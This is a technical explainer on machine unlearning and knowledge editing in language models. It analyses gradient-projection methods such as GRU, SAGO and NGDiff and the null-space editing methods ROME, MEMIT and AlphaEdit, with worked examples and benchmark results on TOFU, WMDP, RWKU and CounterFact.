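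The general theorem measures the gap between unlearning and retraining by the Rényi divergence $D$ of order $\alpha>1$, which is zero when the two produce models with the same probabilities. Suppose that $N$ datasets share a trained model but have retrained models at least $\Delta$ apart. Let $u$ be the probability that the algorithm, when asked to delete nothing, moves a model by more than some distance below $\Delta/2$. For a deterministic learner, one form of the bound is

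$$D\ge\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\log\frac{N-1}{N}-\log u$$

With two datasets, $\alpha=2$ and $u=0.001$, $D$ must be at least 5.5. The condition on $u$ excludes the trivial solution of returning the same useless model for every input. For hard-margin support vector machines, which separate two classes with the widest possible gap, the retrained models can be arbitrarily far apart. Radić and colleagues show that a useful algorithm then cannot have any fixed finite guarantee, even when it only has to delete one example.

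An algorithm can avoid the limit if the model stores extra information about its training data, and Radić and colleagues calculated how much is necessary. In their construction, when the threshold learner trains on 1,000 examples from a million possible positions, its ordinary output carries about 10 bits of information about the dataset. To support exact deletion of up to 100 examples, it would have to carry about 1,000 bits.

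The theorem concerns algorithms that must match retraining for every possible dataset and every permitted request, so it doesn't rule out success on a particular request. Its setting includes plain gradient ascent and NPO without a retain loss, but not methods that use a retain set. Language models memorise far more than a threshold learner does, but it isn't known whether an unlearning algorithm could use what they memorise, or how large the bound is for modern architectures.

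DUSK gives a practical example of the same difficulty. The forgotten document describes 72 professors, 60 of whom also appear elsewhere, but its text doesn't indicate which 60. An algorithm without the other four documents would have to work this out from the model itself. A small retain sample helps only with the professors it includes.

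## Gradient projection in unlearning: how it works and where it fails

At each forgetting step, gradient projection computes a retain gradient from a sample of the retain data and removes the component of the forget gradient that conflicts with it. To first order, the corrected step doesn't raise the retain loss, and it usually still makes the model forget.

### Removing the conflicting component

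GRU, the method that Wang and colleagues proposed, solves a small optimisation problem at every step. It finds the vector $\tilde g_f$ closest to the forget gradient that doesn't conflict with the retain gradient:

$$\min_{\tilde g_f}\ \|\tilde g_f-g_f\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\tilde g_f\cdot g_r\ge 0$$

If the gradients don't conflict, the solution is $g_f$ itself. If they do, the solution is orthogonal to $g_r$ and differs from $g_f$ by a multiple of $g_r$. One formula covers both cases:

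$$\tilde g_f=g_f+\frac{\max(-g_f\cdot g_r,\,0)}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r$$

For example, let $g_f=(2,\,-4)$ and $g_r=(1,\,1)$. Their inner product is $-2$ and the squared length of $g_r$ is 2, so the formula adds $g_r$ to $g_f$. The result, $(3,\,-3)$, is orthogonal to $g_r$.

Computing the gradient on the whole retain set at every step would be too slow. GRU therefore takes a small batch each time and projects against a running average:

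$$\bar g_r^{(t)}=(1-\gamma)\,\bar g_r^{(t-1)}+\gamma\,g_r^{(t)}$$

A smaller $\gamma$ gives more weight to earlier batches. If the projected gradient is longer than a set limit, GRU shortens it to that limit.

Wang and colleagues added GRU to five unlearning losses on TOFU and found that both forgetting and retention improved. With gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B, the logarithm of forget quality rose from −16.93 to −3.52 when the model had to forget 5% of the authors, though forget quality remained below the 0.05 threshold. Projection can improve forget quality because plain gradient ascent changes the model so much that its answers no longer resemble those of a model that never saw the data. On WMDP and on MUSE, a benchmark built from news articles and books, better retention sometimes came with slightly weaker forgetting.

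### Projecting by module or by single weight

PCGrad, the multi-task method behind this idea, projects each task's gradient against the other's. Xiao and colleagues adapted it to unlearning by projecting only the forget gradient, because they treat retention as the main goal. They also apply the projection separately to each module $j$ of the network, and add the retain gradient afterwards:

$$g^{j}=\lambda\,g_r^{j}+\tilde g_f^{j}$$

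Projecting gradients separately in each module can remove conflicts that are outweighed when the inner product is summed over the whole model. Suppose the inner product of the two gradients is $+5$ in one module and $-3$ in another. The total is $+2$, so a projection over the whole model would change nothing, while a projection by module would remove the conflict in the second. When WMDP biology was unlearned using gradient ascent and a retain loss, the MMLU score was 53.0% with projection by module and 51.0% with projection over the whole model.

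In April 2026, Xiao and colleagues took this further with SAGO, which decides separately for every weight $i$:

$$g_i=\begin{cases}g_{f,i} & \text{if } g_{f,i}\,g_{r,i}\ge 0\\[2pt] \lambda\,g_{r,i} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For each weight, SAGO uses the forget gradient if both gradients would move the weight in the same direction, and the retain gradient if they would move it in opposite directions. As a result, no weight moves against the retain gradient. The reasoning is that different weights have different functions, and that a weight with opposing gradients carries general knowledge.

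In the earlier example with $\lambda=1$, PCGrad adds $(1,\,1)$ to the projected gradient and gets $(4,\,-2)$, whose second entry still has the opposite sign to the retain gradient's. SAGO gets $(2,\,1)$, which matches the retain gradient's sign in both entries. But the inner product with the forget gradient is 16 for PCGrad and zero for SAGO, so SAGO's step makes no first-order progress in forgetting.

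Real updates are less extreme. Xiao and colleagues averaged the cosines over 100 steps on WMDP's cybersecurity data:

| Method | Update and forget gradient | Update and retain gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| PCGrad | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| SAGO | 0.17 | 0.57 |

They also claim to prove that SAGO's update is always closer to the retain gradient than PCGrad's when $\lambda=1$. This isn't true in general. If $g_r=(1,\,1)$ and $g_f=(-0.5,\,0.1)$, the cosine similarity between the update and the retain gradient is 0.96 for PCGrad and 0.77 for SAGO. SAGO's advantage is therefore an average over the gradients that occurred in training.

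### Equal lengths, penalties and forgetting first

A method can also avoid conflict without projecting anything. Normalised gradient difference (NGDiff), the method of Bu and colleagues, scales both gradients to length 1 before adding them:

$$g=\frac{g_r}{\|g_r\|}+\frac{g_f}{\|g_f\|}$$

If $c$ is the cosine between the two gradients, then

$$g\cdot g_r=\|g_r\|(1+c),\qquad g\cdot g_f=\|g_f\|(1+c)$$

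Neither product can be negative, so a small enough step never raises either loss to first order. A plain sum of the two gradients can raise the retain loss, because a much longer forget gradient can outweigh the retain gradient. This can't happen when the gradients have equal lengths, and at a cosine of $-1$ they then cancel completely.

NGDiff also uses the curvature of the retain loss to set the learning rate, at half the limit beyond which a step would raise that loss. Every ten steps, Bu and colleagues estimate this rate without computing the Hessian. They measure the retain loss at the current weights and one step forwards and backwards along the update, then fit a parabola through the three values.

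NGDiff was tested by having several models forget 10% of the TOFU authors and scoring their answers about the retained authors by overlap with the correct wording. Llama-2-7B scored 0.724 with NGDiff and 0.324 with equally weighted gradient difference, and it reproduced almost none of the forgotten text with either method. NGDiff's scores ranged from 0.428 for Falcon-1B to 0.996 for Mistral-7B. Part of the benefit comes from the automatic learning rate, which raised NGDiff's score on Phi-1.5 from 0.61 to 0.75.

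Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGTAO*, add a penalty to the loss when the gradients conflict:

$$R=\left(\frac{1-c}{2}\right)^{k}\ \text{if } c<0,\qquad R=0\ \text{otherwise}$$

The penalty pushes the model towards weights where the two gradients conflict less, but it doesn't remove the conflict from any given step. AGTAO lowered Zephyr-7B's score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 44.0% to 25.3% and left its MMLU score at about 58%. AGTAO also trains the model to resist attempts to revive the forgotten knowledge, so the result doesn't show how much the penalty contributed. A method may also do little damage because it has suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it, as Li and colleagues warn about cautious methods.

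BLUR, which Reisizadeh and colleagues proposed in 2025, puts forgetting first. It treats unlearning as a bi-level problem, in which one optimisation problem sets the limits for another. In its general form, a problem that gives priority to forgetting is

$$\min_{\theta}\ L_r(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta\in\arg\min_{\theta'}L_f(\theta')$$

The aim is to find the model that retains most among those that forget best. Projection instead prioritizes retention, since it forgets only as far as the retain gradient allows.

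In the comparison by Xiao and colleagues, BLUR with RMU's loss scored 27.6% on WMDP biology and 53.5% on MMLU, while SAGO with gradient ascent scored 26.0% and 54.1%. For cybersecurity, forgetting was similar, but the MMLU gap was wider, with BLUR at 55.6% and SAGO at 59.7%. Because the two methods used different forget losses, these figures don't show which priority is better.

### Results on WMDP and RWKU

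Xiao and colleagues tested projection with three forget losses, each combined with a retain loss. On WMDP, they used Zephyr-7B, with general Wikipedia text as the retain set. On RWKU, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to forget 50 celebrities at once, with Wikipedia passages about 50 other people as the retain set.

| Forget loss and method | WMDP biology | MMLU | RWKU targets | RWKU neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
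| Before unlearning | 64.4% | 59.8% | 83.2 | 85.1 |
| Gradient ascent, plain sum | 24.7% | 25.1% | 10.7 | 15.5 |
| Gradient ascent, PCGrad | 24.5% | 53.0% | 2.3 | 18.8 |
| Gradient ascent, SAGO | 26.0% | 54.1% | 3.9 | 32.1 |
| NPO, plain sum | 30.5% | 38.2% | 8.9 | 13.1 |
| NPO, PCGrad | 32.9% | 55.4% | 3.0 | 28.4 |
| NPO, SAGO | 30.0% | 56.0% | 5.4 | 41.7 |
| SimNPO, plain sum | 26.1% | 26.7% | 9.0 | 44.9 |
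| SimNPO, PCGrad | 28.7% | 56.4% | 13.3 | 53.5 |
| SimNPO, SAGO | 28.2% | 57.4% | 12.9 | 56.9 |

On WMDP biology, projection preserved most of the model's general ability. SimNPO without projection cut MMLU from 59.8% to 26.7%, close to guessing. MMLU was 56.4% with PCGrad and 57.4% with SAGO, and the model forgot about as much in all three cases. Most of the gain came from using either form of projection. SAGO's extra point over PCGrad could be chance, and Xiao and colleagues give no margin of error. They also adjusted the loss weights where necessary to match the baseline's forgetting, so tuning may account for some of the improvement over SimNPO without projection.

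The neighbour scores on RWKU are much worse. Even the best method lowered the score from 85.1 to 56.9, a loss of a third. The projection formula suggests several reasons: projection is exact only for small steps, relies on an estimated gradient, protects only the data in the retain sample, and leaves little of the forget gradient when that gradient nearly opposes the retain gradient.

### Steps that are too long for the guarantee

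The two-fact model shows how a method can do damage before projection detects any conflict. With weights $(1,\,0.5)$, the model outputs 1 for both fact A (input $(1,\,0)$) and fact B (input $(0.6,\,0.8)$). The aim is to lower A's output to 0 without changing B's.

Because B's gradient is zero at the start, projection doesn't change the first step, which lowers B's output to 0.94 with $\eta=0.1$. B's gradient is then nonzero, and projection holds its output at 0.94 while A's falls to 0. The final loss on B is 0.0018, 99% less than the 0.18 under plain removal. The remaining loss comes from the first step, which projection doesn't undo. With $\eta=0.5$, that step would lower B's output to 0.7, and the final loss would be 0.045.

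Curvature could supply the information that the gradient lacks. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Interference-Aware Multi-Task Unlearning*, derive the best update at a minimum of the retain loss. For a fixed amount of first-order forgetting, the update that raises a quadratic retain loss least is proportional to

$$-H_r^{-1}g_f$$

The formula requires positive curvature in every direction. If we add a tiny amount to the two-fact model's Hessian to meet this requirement, the formula gives almost exactly $\Delta=(-1,\,0.75)$, the change that removes A and keeps B's output at 1. However, computing the full inverse Hessian isn't feasible for a large language model. Huang and colleagues use gradient projection in their own method.

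The change $(-1,\,0.75)$ is also 1.25 times as long as the change made by plain removal. In general, if $\theta$ is the angle between two inputs of length 1, keeping the second output fixed requires a change $1/\sin\theta$ times as long. An input overlap of 0.99 makes it about seven times as long. The extra length doesn't harm B in this linear model, but in a deep network the retain gradient changes direction as the weights move, so a longer path can cause more damage that the first-order formula doesn't predict.

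Wang and colleagues do prove a result for GRU that takes curvature into account. Let $\phi$ be the angle between the two gradients, $L$ an upper limit on the curvature of the retain loss in any direction, and $\ell$ a lower limit on its curvature along the forget gradient. A projected step with $\eta\le2/L$ leaves the retain loss no higher than an unprojected step if

$$\ell\ge L\sin^2\phi$$

This requires the curvature along the forget gradient to be at least 75% of the maximum when the cosine is $-0.5$, and at least 99% when it is $-0.1$. Curvature in language models differs greatly between directions, so the condition will rarely hold. Projection can still help when it doesn't hold, but the theorem no longer applies. Even when the theorem does apply, it guarantees only that projection does no more harm than the plain step, so projection may still do some harm.

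The optimiser can also undo a projection, because AdamW rescales each weight's gradient separately. The projected gradient $(3,\,-3)$ is orthogonal to the retain gradient $(1,\,1)$, but if AdamW halves its first entry, the two conflict again. This affects SAGO less, because multiplying by a positive number doesn't change a sign. But AdamW also averages over past gradients, which can still make a weight's update conflict with the current retain gradient.

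### Noise in the retain gradient

A projected step is orthogonal to the estimated retain gradient, not to the true one. Suppose the estimate is the true gradient plus random noise, and that the noise is orthogonal to both the true gradient and the forget gradient. Random vectors come close to this in a space with billions of dimensions. If $\rho$ is the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient, the conflict that remains after projection is

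$$\tilde g_f\cdot g_r=(1-\rho^2)\,g_f\cdot g_r$$

An estimate with $\rho=0.9$ removes 81% of the conflict, and one with $\rho=0.5$ removes only 25%. The problem is likely to be worst for a well-trained model, whose true retain gradient is small compared with the noise between batches.

Larger batches would help but need more computation, so GRU uses a running average of gradients instead. With $\gamma=0.1$, one of the values Wang and colleagues tried, this average reduces noise over a long run about as much as averaging 19 batches. But the weights change between batches, so the older gradients in the average were computed with outdated weights. This matters particularly on WMDP, where GRU ran for only 20 steps and such an average would cover most of the run. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off and choose $\gamma$ by testing different values on validation data.

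### Data outside the retain sample

Projection can also move damage from sampled data to unsampled data. Suppose the two-fact model must also output 0.5 for a third input, $(0,\,1)$, which isn't in the retain sample. This input doesn't overlap with fact A, so plain removal leaves its output unchanged. The projected change $(-1,\,0.75)$ raises the output to 1.25.

| Change to the weights | Loss on fact B | Loss on the third input |
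|---|---|---|
| Plain removal, $(-1,\,0)$ | 0.18 | 0 |
| Projected removal, $(-1,\,0.75)$ | 0 | 0.28 |

The total loss is higher after projection because the method has to change the second weight to cancel the effect on B, and the third input also uses that weight. A test limited to the retain sample would show no damage.

The RWKU experiment has the same weakness. The retain set described 50 unrelated people, but the neighbour test covered facts close to the forgotten ones, so the retain gradient may have contained little information about those facts. This probably explains a large part of the gap, although Xiao and colleagues didn't test it by adding neighbour facts to the retain set.

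Huang and colleagues provide a more direct test, using a vision model that performs several tasks with one shared set of weights, called a backbone. The model labels the objects in indoor photographs (segmentation) and estimates depth and the direction each surface faces. An unlearning request can cover every task on an image or only one. Unlearning only an image's segmentation can interfere with the other tasks on that image, or with segmentation on other images.

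To protect three groups of data, the method projects the forget gradient against each group's retain gradient in turn. Huang and colleagues made the model forget the segmentation of 10% of the images, then repeated the experiment without one of the three constraints. The table gives scores on retained images, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Constraints | Segmentation | Depth | Surface direction |
|---|---|---|---|
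| Before unlearning | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| All three | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| No segmentation of retained images | 0.28 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| No other tasks on forgotten images | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| No other tasks on retained images | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Without the constraint for segmentation on retained images, the model largely lost the ability to segment any image. The other two constraints protected depth and surface direction but barely protected segmentation, even though one of them came from the same retained photographs. A retain sample must therefore represent the abilities that unlearning puts at risk, as well as the right images or texts.

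Including data in the sample doesn't fully protect it either. A step orthogonal to the average retain gradient can raise the loss on some retained examples and lower it on others. Separate constraints reduce this problem, but projecting against them one after another guarantees only the last constraint, because each projection can undo earlier ones. For example, projecting $(0,\,1)$ against $(1,\,0)$ leaves it unchanged, because the two are already orthogonal. Projecting it next against $(0.6,\,0.8)$ gives $(-0.48,\,0.36)$, which conflicts with $(1,\,0)$.

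Wang and colleagues note that a retain set may be unrepresentative. TOFU's contains fictitious authors, but the developer wants to preserve knowledge of every subject. So they propose a variant, task vector rectified unlearning (TRU), that needs no retain data. It resembles task vector subtraction, but computes a separate weight change for each forget text, corrects each change to try to protect the other forget texts, and then subtracts the average. Those other texts stand in for retained data, although the model is supposed to forget them too. When Llama-2-7B forgot 10% of the authors without any retain data, its utility fell from 0.63 to 0.47 with TRU and to 0.29 with NPO.

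### Nearly opposed gradients

When the gradients conflict, projection shortens the forget gradient to $\|g_f\|\sin\phi$, where $\phi$ is the angle between them. The first-order progress in forgetting shrinks even faster, in proportion to $\sin^2\phi$:

| Cosine | Length left | Forgetting progress left |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 87% | 75% |
| −0.9 | 44% | 19% |
| −0.99 | 14% | 2% |

At a cosine of $-1$, projection removes the entire update. Wang and colleagues suggest drawing another batch from the forget set when this happens. That works if the opposition was specific to the batch, but not if the forget and retain sets contain the same facts. Raising the learning rate to restore the lost progress makes the step $1/\sin\phi$ times as long as the unprojected one, which increases the risk of damage from curvature.

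Nearly opposite gradients don't seem to be the main problem on WMDP. On the cybersecurity data, the average cosine between the two gradients was $-0.52$ during training with PCGrad. At that angle, projection keeps about 73% of the first-order progress. Conflicts could still be stronger than this average in some modules or at some steps, and Xiao and colleagues give no cosines for RWKU, where neighbouring facts overlap more with the forgotten ones.

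Bai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning*, look for conflict in separate directions within a weight matrix. They start from the sum of the forget and retain gradients for that matrix, and use a singular value decomposition to write it as a sum of simple components:

$$G_f+G_r=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_iv_i^{\top}$$

The singular value $\sigma_i$ gives the size of component $i$. Let $a_i$ be the cosine between the vectors $G_fv_i$ and $G_rv_i$, the parts of the two gradients that act on the input direction $v_i$. Their proposition, published in August 2026, states that a small step along component $i$ can't improve both losses if

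$$a_i<-\frac{\min(\|G_fv_i\|,\,\|G_rv_i\|)}{\max(\|G_fv_i\|,\,\|G_rv_i\|)}$$

If one vector is twice as long as the other, this happens when the cosine is below $-0.5$. Any such step that improves forgetting then harms retention, and vice versa. The proposition covers only steps along one component, so it doesn't rule out an update that combines several components and improves both losses.

Bai and colleagues also prove that a component has a negative $a_i$ if its singular value is small compared with the lengths of the two vectors, because the vectors must then largely cancel. Their method relies on this to drop the weakest 30% of components from each update without computing the two gradients separately. But a small singular value doesn't always imply a trade-off. If the vectors have equal length, the threshold is $-1$, and a small step along the component improves both losses however small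 $\sigma_i$ is, unless the vectors cancel entirely. NGDiff relies on the same fact.

The measured gains in language models were modest. Bai and colleagues tested their method on TOFU with Llama-2-7B by adding it to a strong baseline. When the model was trained to forget 10% of the authors, utility rose from 0.731 to 0.748 and the forgetting score from 0.951 to 0.956. At 5%, the forgetting score also rose, but utility fell from 0.752 to 0.728.

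### Conflicts within the forget data

All these methods compare the forget gradient with the retain gradient, but the forget gradient is an average over texts that may conflict with one another. Such conflicts happen most easily in counterfactual tuning, which trains the model on invented facts to replace the real ones. One invented passage might place Stephen King's birth in Beijing and another in London.

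*On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, nearly half of the pairs of invented passages had conflicting gradients, compared with fewer than 10% of the pairs of true passages about the same person. If two gradients have equal length and a cosine of $-0.5$, their average is half as long as either, so averaging cancels much of the training signal before any projection.

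Ye and colleagues measured the damage by dividing the fall in accuracy on retained facts by the fall on facts to be forgotten. On RWKU, the ratio was 1.30 for training on invented passages and 0.28 for gradient ascent. Training on the invented passages lowered accuracy from 92% to 62% on the facts to be forgotten and from 92% to 53% on retained facts.

Contradictions aren't the only possible cause. Ye and colleagues also found that training on false statements made the model invent facts about unrelated subjects. AltPO, another method that uses invented answers, had a ratio of only 0.61. But a more careful procedure for writing the passages removed the contradictions and reduced the damage, though it required more computation. Projection against the retain gradient couldn't have done this, because it acts only after the forget gradients have been averaged.

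## Editing single facts: key overlap and the limits of null-space projection

Gradient projection gives only a first-order guarantee, which weakens as steps get longer. Knowledge editors can do better because they usually change one matrix in each of a few layers, and such a matrix's output is linear in its weights. This gives an exact formula for how an edit changes the matrix's output on any other input, however large the edit is. AlphaEdit, a popular editing method, uses this linearity to guarantee that edits leave preserved facts unchanged. In practice the guarantee doesn't hold exactly, and some models stop working after several thousand edits.

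### A layer as a store of keys and values

In each layer of a transformer, a feed-forward block processes every token. A matrix and a nonlinear function first turn the block's input into a long activation vector $k$, and a second matrix $W$ then turns $k$ into the block's output, $v=Wk$. In 2020, Mor Geva and colleagues proposed reading such blocks as memories. In this view, the vector $k$ at the last token of a subject such as "Eiffel Tower" is a key, and $v$ is the value stored under it, which later layers use to produce the answer. In Llama-3-8B, a key has 14,336 entries and a value has 4,096.

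To make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, an editor first looks for a new value $v_e$. It leaves the weights alone and adjusts the block's output by gradient descent until the model answers "Rome". It then changes $W$ so that the subject's key $k_e$ returns $v_e$. Many changes would do this. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, chooses the one that least disturbs a sample of other facts. With the sampled keys as the columns of $K$ and their values as the columns of $V$, it solves

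$$\min_{\hat W}\ \|\hat WK-V\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\hat Wk_e=v_e$$

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, set out the solution step by step. They assume that the existing $W$ already fits the sample as well as a linear map can, so that $WKK^{\top}=VK^{\top}$. With a Lagrange multiplier $\Lambda$ for the constraint, the new matrix satisfies $\hat WKK^{\top}=VK^{\top}+\Lambda k_e^{\top}$. Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing $C=KK^{\top}$ gives

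$$\hat W=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_e)^{\top},\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_e-Wk_e}{k_e^{\top}C^{-1}k_e}$$

The matrix $C$ measures how strongly the sampled keys use each direction, and its inverse shifts the edit towards directions that few of them use. In the two-fact example, this formula gives exactly the change $(-1,\,0.75)$ that removes fact A and keeps fact B.

MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer), from the same group, edits many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. Let $K_1$ and $V_1$ hold the keys and new values of the facts to edit, let $R=V_1-WK_1$ be the difference that the edit has to make up, and let $K_0$ hold the keys to preserve. MEMIT minimises the sum of the errors on both groups, which gives

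$$\Delta=RK_1^{\top}\left(K_0K_0^{\top}+K_1K_1^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

Nobody has a list of everything a model knows, so editors usually build $K_0$ from 100,000 facts drawn at random from Wikipedia (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024, *AlphaEdit*).

### How much one edit shifts another fact

Suppose ROME edits the fact with key $k_e$, and another fact has the key $k_j$. Multiplying the change in $W$ by $k_j$ shows how far the other fact's value moves:

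$$\hat Wk_j-Wk_j=p(k_e,k_j)\,(v_e-Wk_e),\qquad p(k_e,k_j)=\frac{k_e^{\top}C^{-1}k_j}{k_e^{\top}C^{-1}k_e}$$

The other value shifts by $p$ times the edit's own size. At $p=1$ it moves as far as the edited value does, and at $p=0$ it stays where it was. The coefficient is the inner product of the two keys after whitening, divided by the squared length of the edited one. Whitening multiplies every key by $C^{-1/2}$, which rescales the space so that the sample as a whole uses all directions equally. An edit leaves another fact's value untouched only if the whitened keys are orthogonal. After a series of edits, the shifts add up:

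$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}p(k_{e_i},k_j)\,\delta_i$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change that edit $i$ made to its own value. The same sum applies to facts edited earlier, so the first edits in a series suffer the most interference from later ones.

Some interference is unavoidable once a layer holds more keys than it has dimensions. Suppose $k_e$ is one of the $N$ sampled keys. Because $C$ is the sum of the outer products of those keys, the squares of the coefficients have a fixed total:

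$$\sum_{j=1}^{N}p(k_e,k_j)^2=\frac1h,\qquad h=k_e^{\top}C^{-1}k_e$$

The edited fact contributes 1 to the total, so the edit is harmless to the rest of the sample only if $h=1$. But the average of $h$ over the sample is the number of dimensions divided by $N$, which is about 0.14 for 100,000 keys in 14,336 dimensions. For a key with that $h$, the total is about 7, of which the other facts contribute about 6. If this is spread evenly, each of them has a coefficient of less than 0.01. The effect of one edit on the other facts would then be very small, though thousands of edits could have a significant effect.

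Such overlap between keys is a form of superposition. Hu and colleagues measured it by computing $p$ for all pairs among 128 subjects from CounterFact, in 11 models from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-13B. They found overlap in every layer of every model. Most values of $p$ were close to zero, but a long tail of pairs overlapped strongly. In the last layers of Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the angles between whitened keys clustered around 90°, but the angles between raw keys did not.

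Within the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 families, kurtosis, a measure of how peaked and heavy-tailed a distribution is, tended to rise with model size. Hu and colleagues take this to mean that larger models store facts with less superposition. Kurtosis alone doesn't fully support that conclusion because it doesn't depend on scale. Doubling every coefficient would double the interference but leave the kurtosis unchanged. Their plots also show values more tightly concentrated around zero in the larger models, which is better evidence for the claim.

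In the long tail, the coefficient between Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky was 1.00 in the first layer of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, as was the coefficient between Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1. Editing that layer to make French Mayakovsky's native language would do the same for Bukovsky. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model treats such facts as closely related, but spelling may be a simpler explanation. Editing methods normally take the key from the subject's last token, the names in each pair end in the same characters, and the first layer has mixed in little information from earlier tokens. If spelling is the cause, these pairs may overlap less in the middle layers, which editing methods usually change.

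Hu and colleagues conclude that superposition is the fundamental reason why long series of edits fail. Their derivation shows how interference arises, but they measured the keys, not the damage. It is also uncertain how fast the damage grows. They expect it to grow in proportion to the number of edits, which requires the shifts from different edits to point in similar directions. Shifts in random directions would partly cancel, so their sum would grow only with the square root of the number of edits.

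### AlphaEdit's guarantee

MEMIT always trades errors on new facts against errors on old ones. Fang and colleagues wanted to remove the trade-off by allowing only changes in the null space of the preserved keys, the directions in which a change has no effect on those keys' values. AlphaEdit multiplies the weight change by a projection matrix $P$ for which $PK_0=0$. It follows that

$$(W+\Delta P)K_0=WK_0=V_0$$

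so every sampled fact keeps its exact value. To find $P$, AlphaEdit computes the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^{\top}$, discards those with nonzero eigenvalues and projects onto the rest. With the old facts safe, the objective no longer needs a term for them:

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \|(W+\Delta P)K_1-V_1\|^2+\|\Delta PK_p\|^2+\|\Delta P\|^2$$

Here $K_p$ holds the keys of facts from earlier rounds of editing, and the second term protects those edits. The third term is a regulariser that keeps the whole change small. Fang and colleagues presented these two terms as supporting parts of the method, but later experiments suggest that they account for much of its effect.

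The original test applied 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100. Efficacy is the share of edits for which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. Generalisation is the same share measured on reworded prompts, and specificity measures whether the model still gives the higher probability to the correct answers about similar subjects.

| Model | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
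|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

Each test compares two answers, so a model that has lost all its knowledge would score around 50% on all three. MEMIT's results are fairly close to that. However, MEMIT reached an efficacy of 98.6% on GPT-J, so its weakness depends heavily on the model.

AlphaEdit's specificity is far better than MEMIT's but still more than 20 points below the original model's. This drop could occur even if the guarantee were exact, because it covers only the sampled keys. The similar subjects in CounterFact may not be in the sample, and their keys can overlap with the edited ones. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026), which adapts the method to merging edits from several parties, also treats the projector as approximate because it is computed from a finite sample.

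### A null space that isn't empty

For the sampled facts themselves, the guarantee fails for a different reason. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit* that $K_0K_0^{\top}$ usually has full rank, as expected with far more keys than dimensions. All its eigenvalues are then positive, so no nonzero change lies in its null space. AlphaEdit can make edits only because it treats small eigenvalues as zero. Fang and colleagues give the cutoff as 0.01 in a footnote, while Liu and colleagues cite 0.02.

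The directions below the cutoff aren't empty, so each edit leaks into the preserved facts. If $u_i$ is the eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ and $\tau$ is the cutoff, the size of the leak satisfies

$$\|\Delta PK_0\|^2=\sum_{\lambda_i<\tau}\lambda_i\,\|\Delta u_i\|^2\ \le\ \tau\,\|\Delta P\|^2$$

A low cutoff limits the leak, but that limit grows in proportion to the size of the accumulated change.

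Liu and colleagues measured the leak while making 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B one at a time. It grew steadily and was often larger under AlphaEdit than under MEMIT, which offers no guarantee against it. The difference may come from the two methods' objectives. MEMIT penalises weight changes in every direction in proportion to how much the preserved keys use it. AlphaEdit blocks changes in the most heavily used directions completely but drops this penalty for all the others, including those just below the cutoff.

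### What the projector contributes

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *FisherEdit* that, for a typical edited layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, only a few dozen of the 14,336 directions have eigenvalues above the cutoff. The projector therefore removes almost nothing and is nearly the identity matrix. When they switched it off and kept the rest of the method the same, efficacy, generalisation and specificity hardly changed over most of the range of settings they tried.

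Changing the weight $\lambda$ on the regulariser had a much larger effect. At $\lambda=10^{-5}$, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude as editing went on, and performance collapsed. At $10^{-4}$ they had large temporary spikes, and from $10^{-3}$ upwards they stayed bounded. Overlap between edits probably contributes to the growth. The history term discourages changes along the keys of earlier edits, so a new edit has to rely on the part of its key that is independent of them. If that part is a hundredth of the key's length, the edit needs a change a hundred times as large, which a strong enough regulariser would prevent.

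The regulariser seems to work more as a safety threshold than as a fine control. Between $\lambda=10^{-3}$ and $\lambda=1$, the average of the three scores varied by 0.8 points on Llama, 0.4 on Olmo-3-7B and 1.6 on Qwen2.5-7B.

The projector may contribute slightly. Yang and colleagues ran an ablation that amounts to AlphaEdit without the projector at $\lambda=10^{-3}$, and its specificity was 72.2%. With the projector at the same $\lambda$, they got 75.0%. These are single runs, but the gap is larger than the variation of about 0.3 points they found between random seeds.

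Lowering the cutoff makes the projector remove more directions. In their experiments this raised specificity but sharply reduced efficacy and generalisation. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes the cause: the projection weakens an edit whose key lies partly in the protected directions. For a single edit without earlier ones, the fraction of the intended change that AlphaEdit achieves is

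$$\frac{\|Pk_e\|^2}{\|Pk_e\|^2+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda=1$, an edit whose projected key has a squared length of 9 gets 90% of the way to the new value. If a stricter projector cuts the squared length to 1, the edit gets only halfway. The directions that encode old facts also encode the subjects of new ones, so a stricter projector can't protect the old facts without weakening some edits.

### Why the two critiques disagree

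Liu and colleagues attribute AlphaEdit's failures to leakage, while Yang and colleagues attribute its successes to regularisation. These accounts are compatible, because a projector that removes a few dozen directions out of 14,336 will let a good deal through, and the regulariser limits the leak by controlling the size of the total change.

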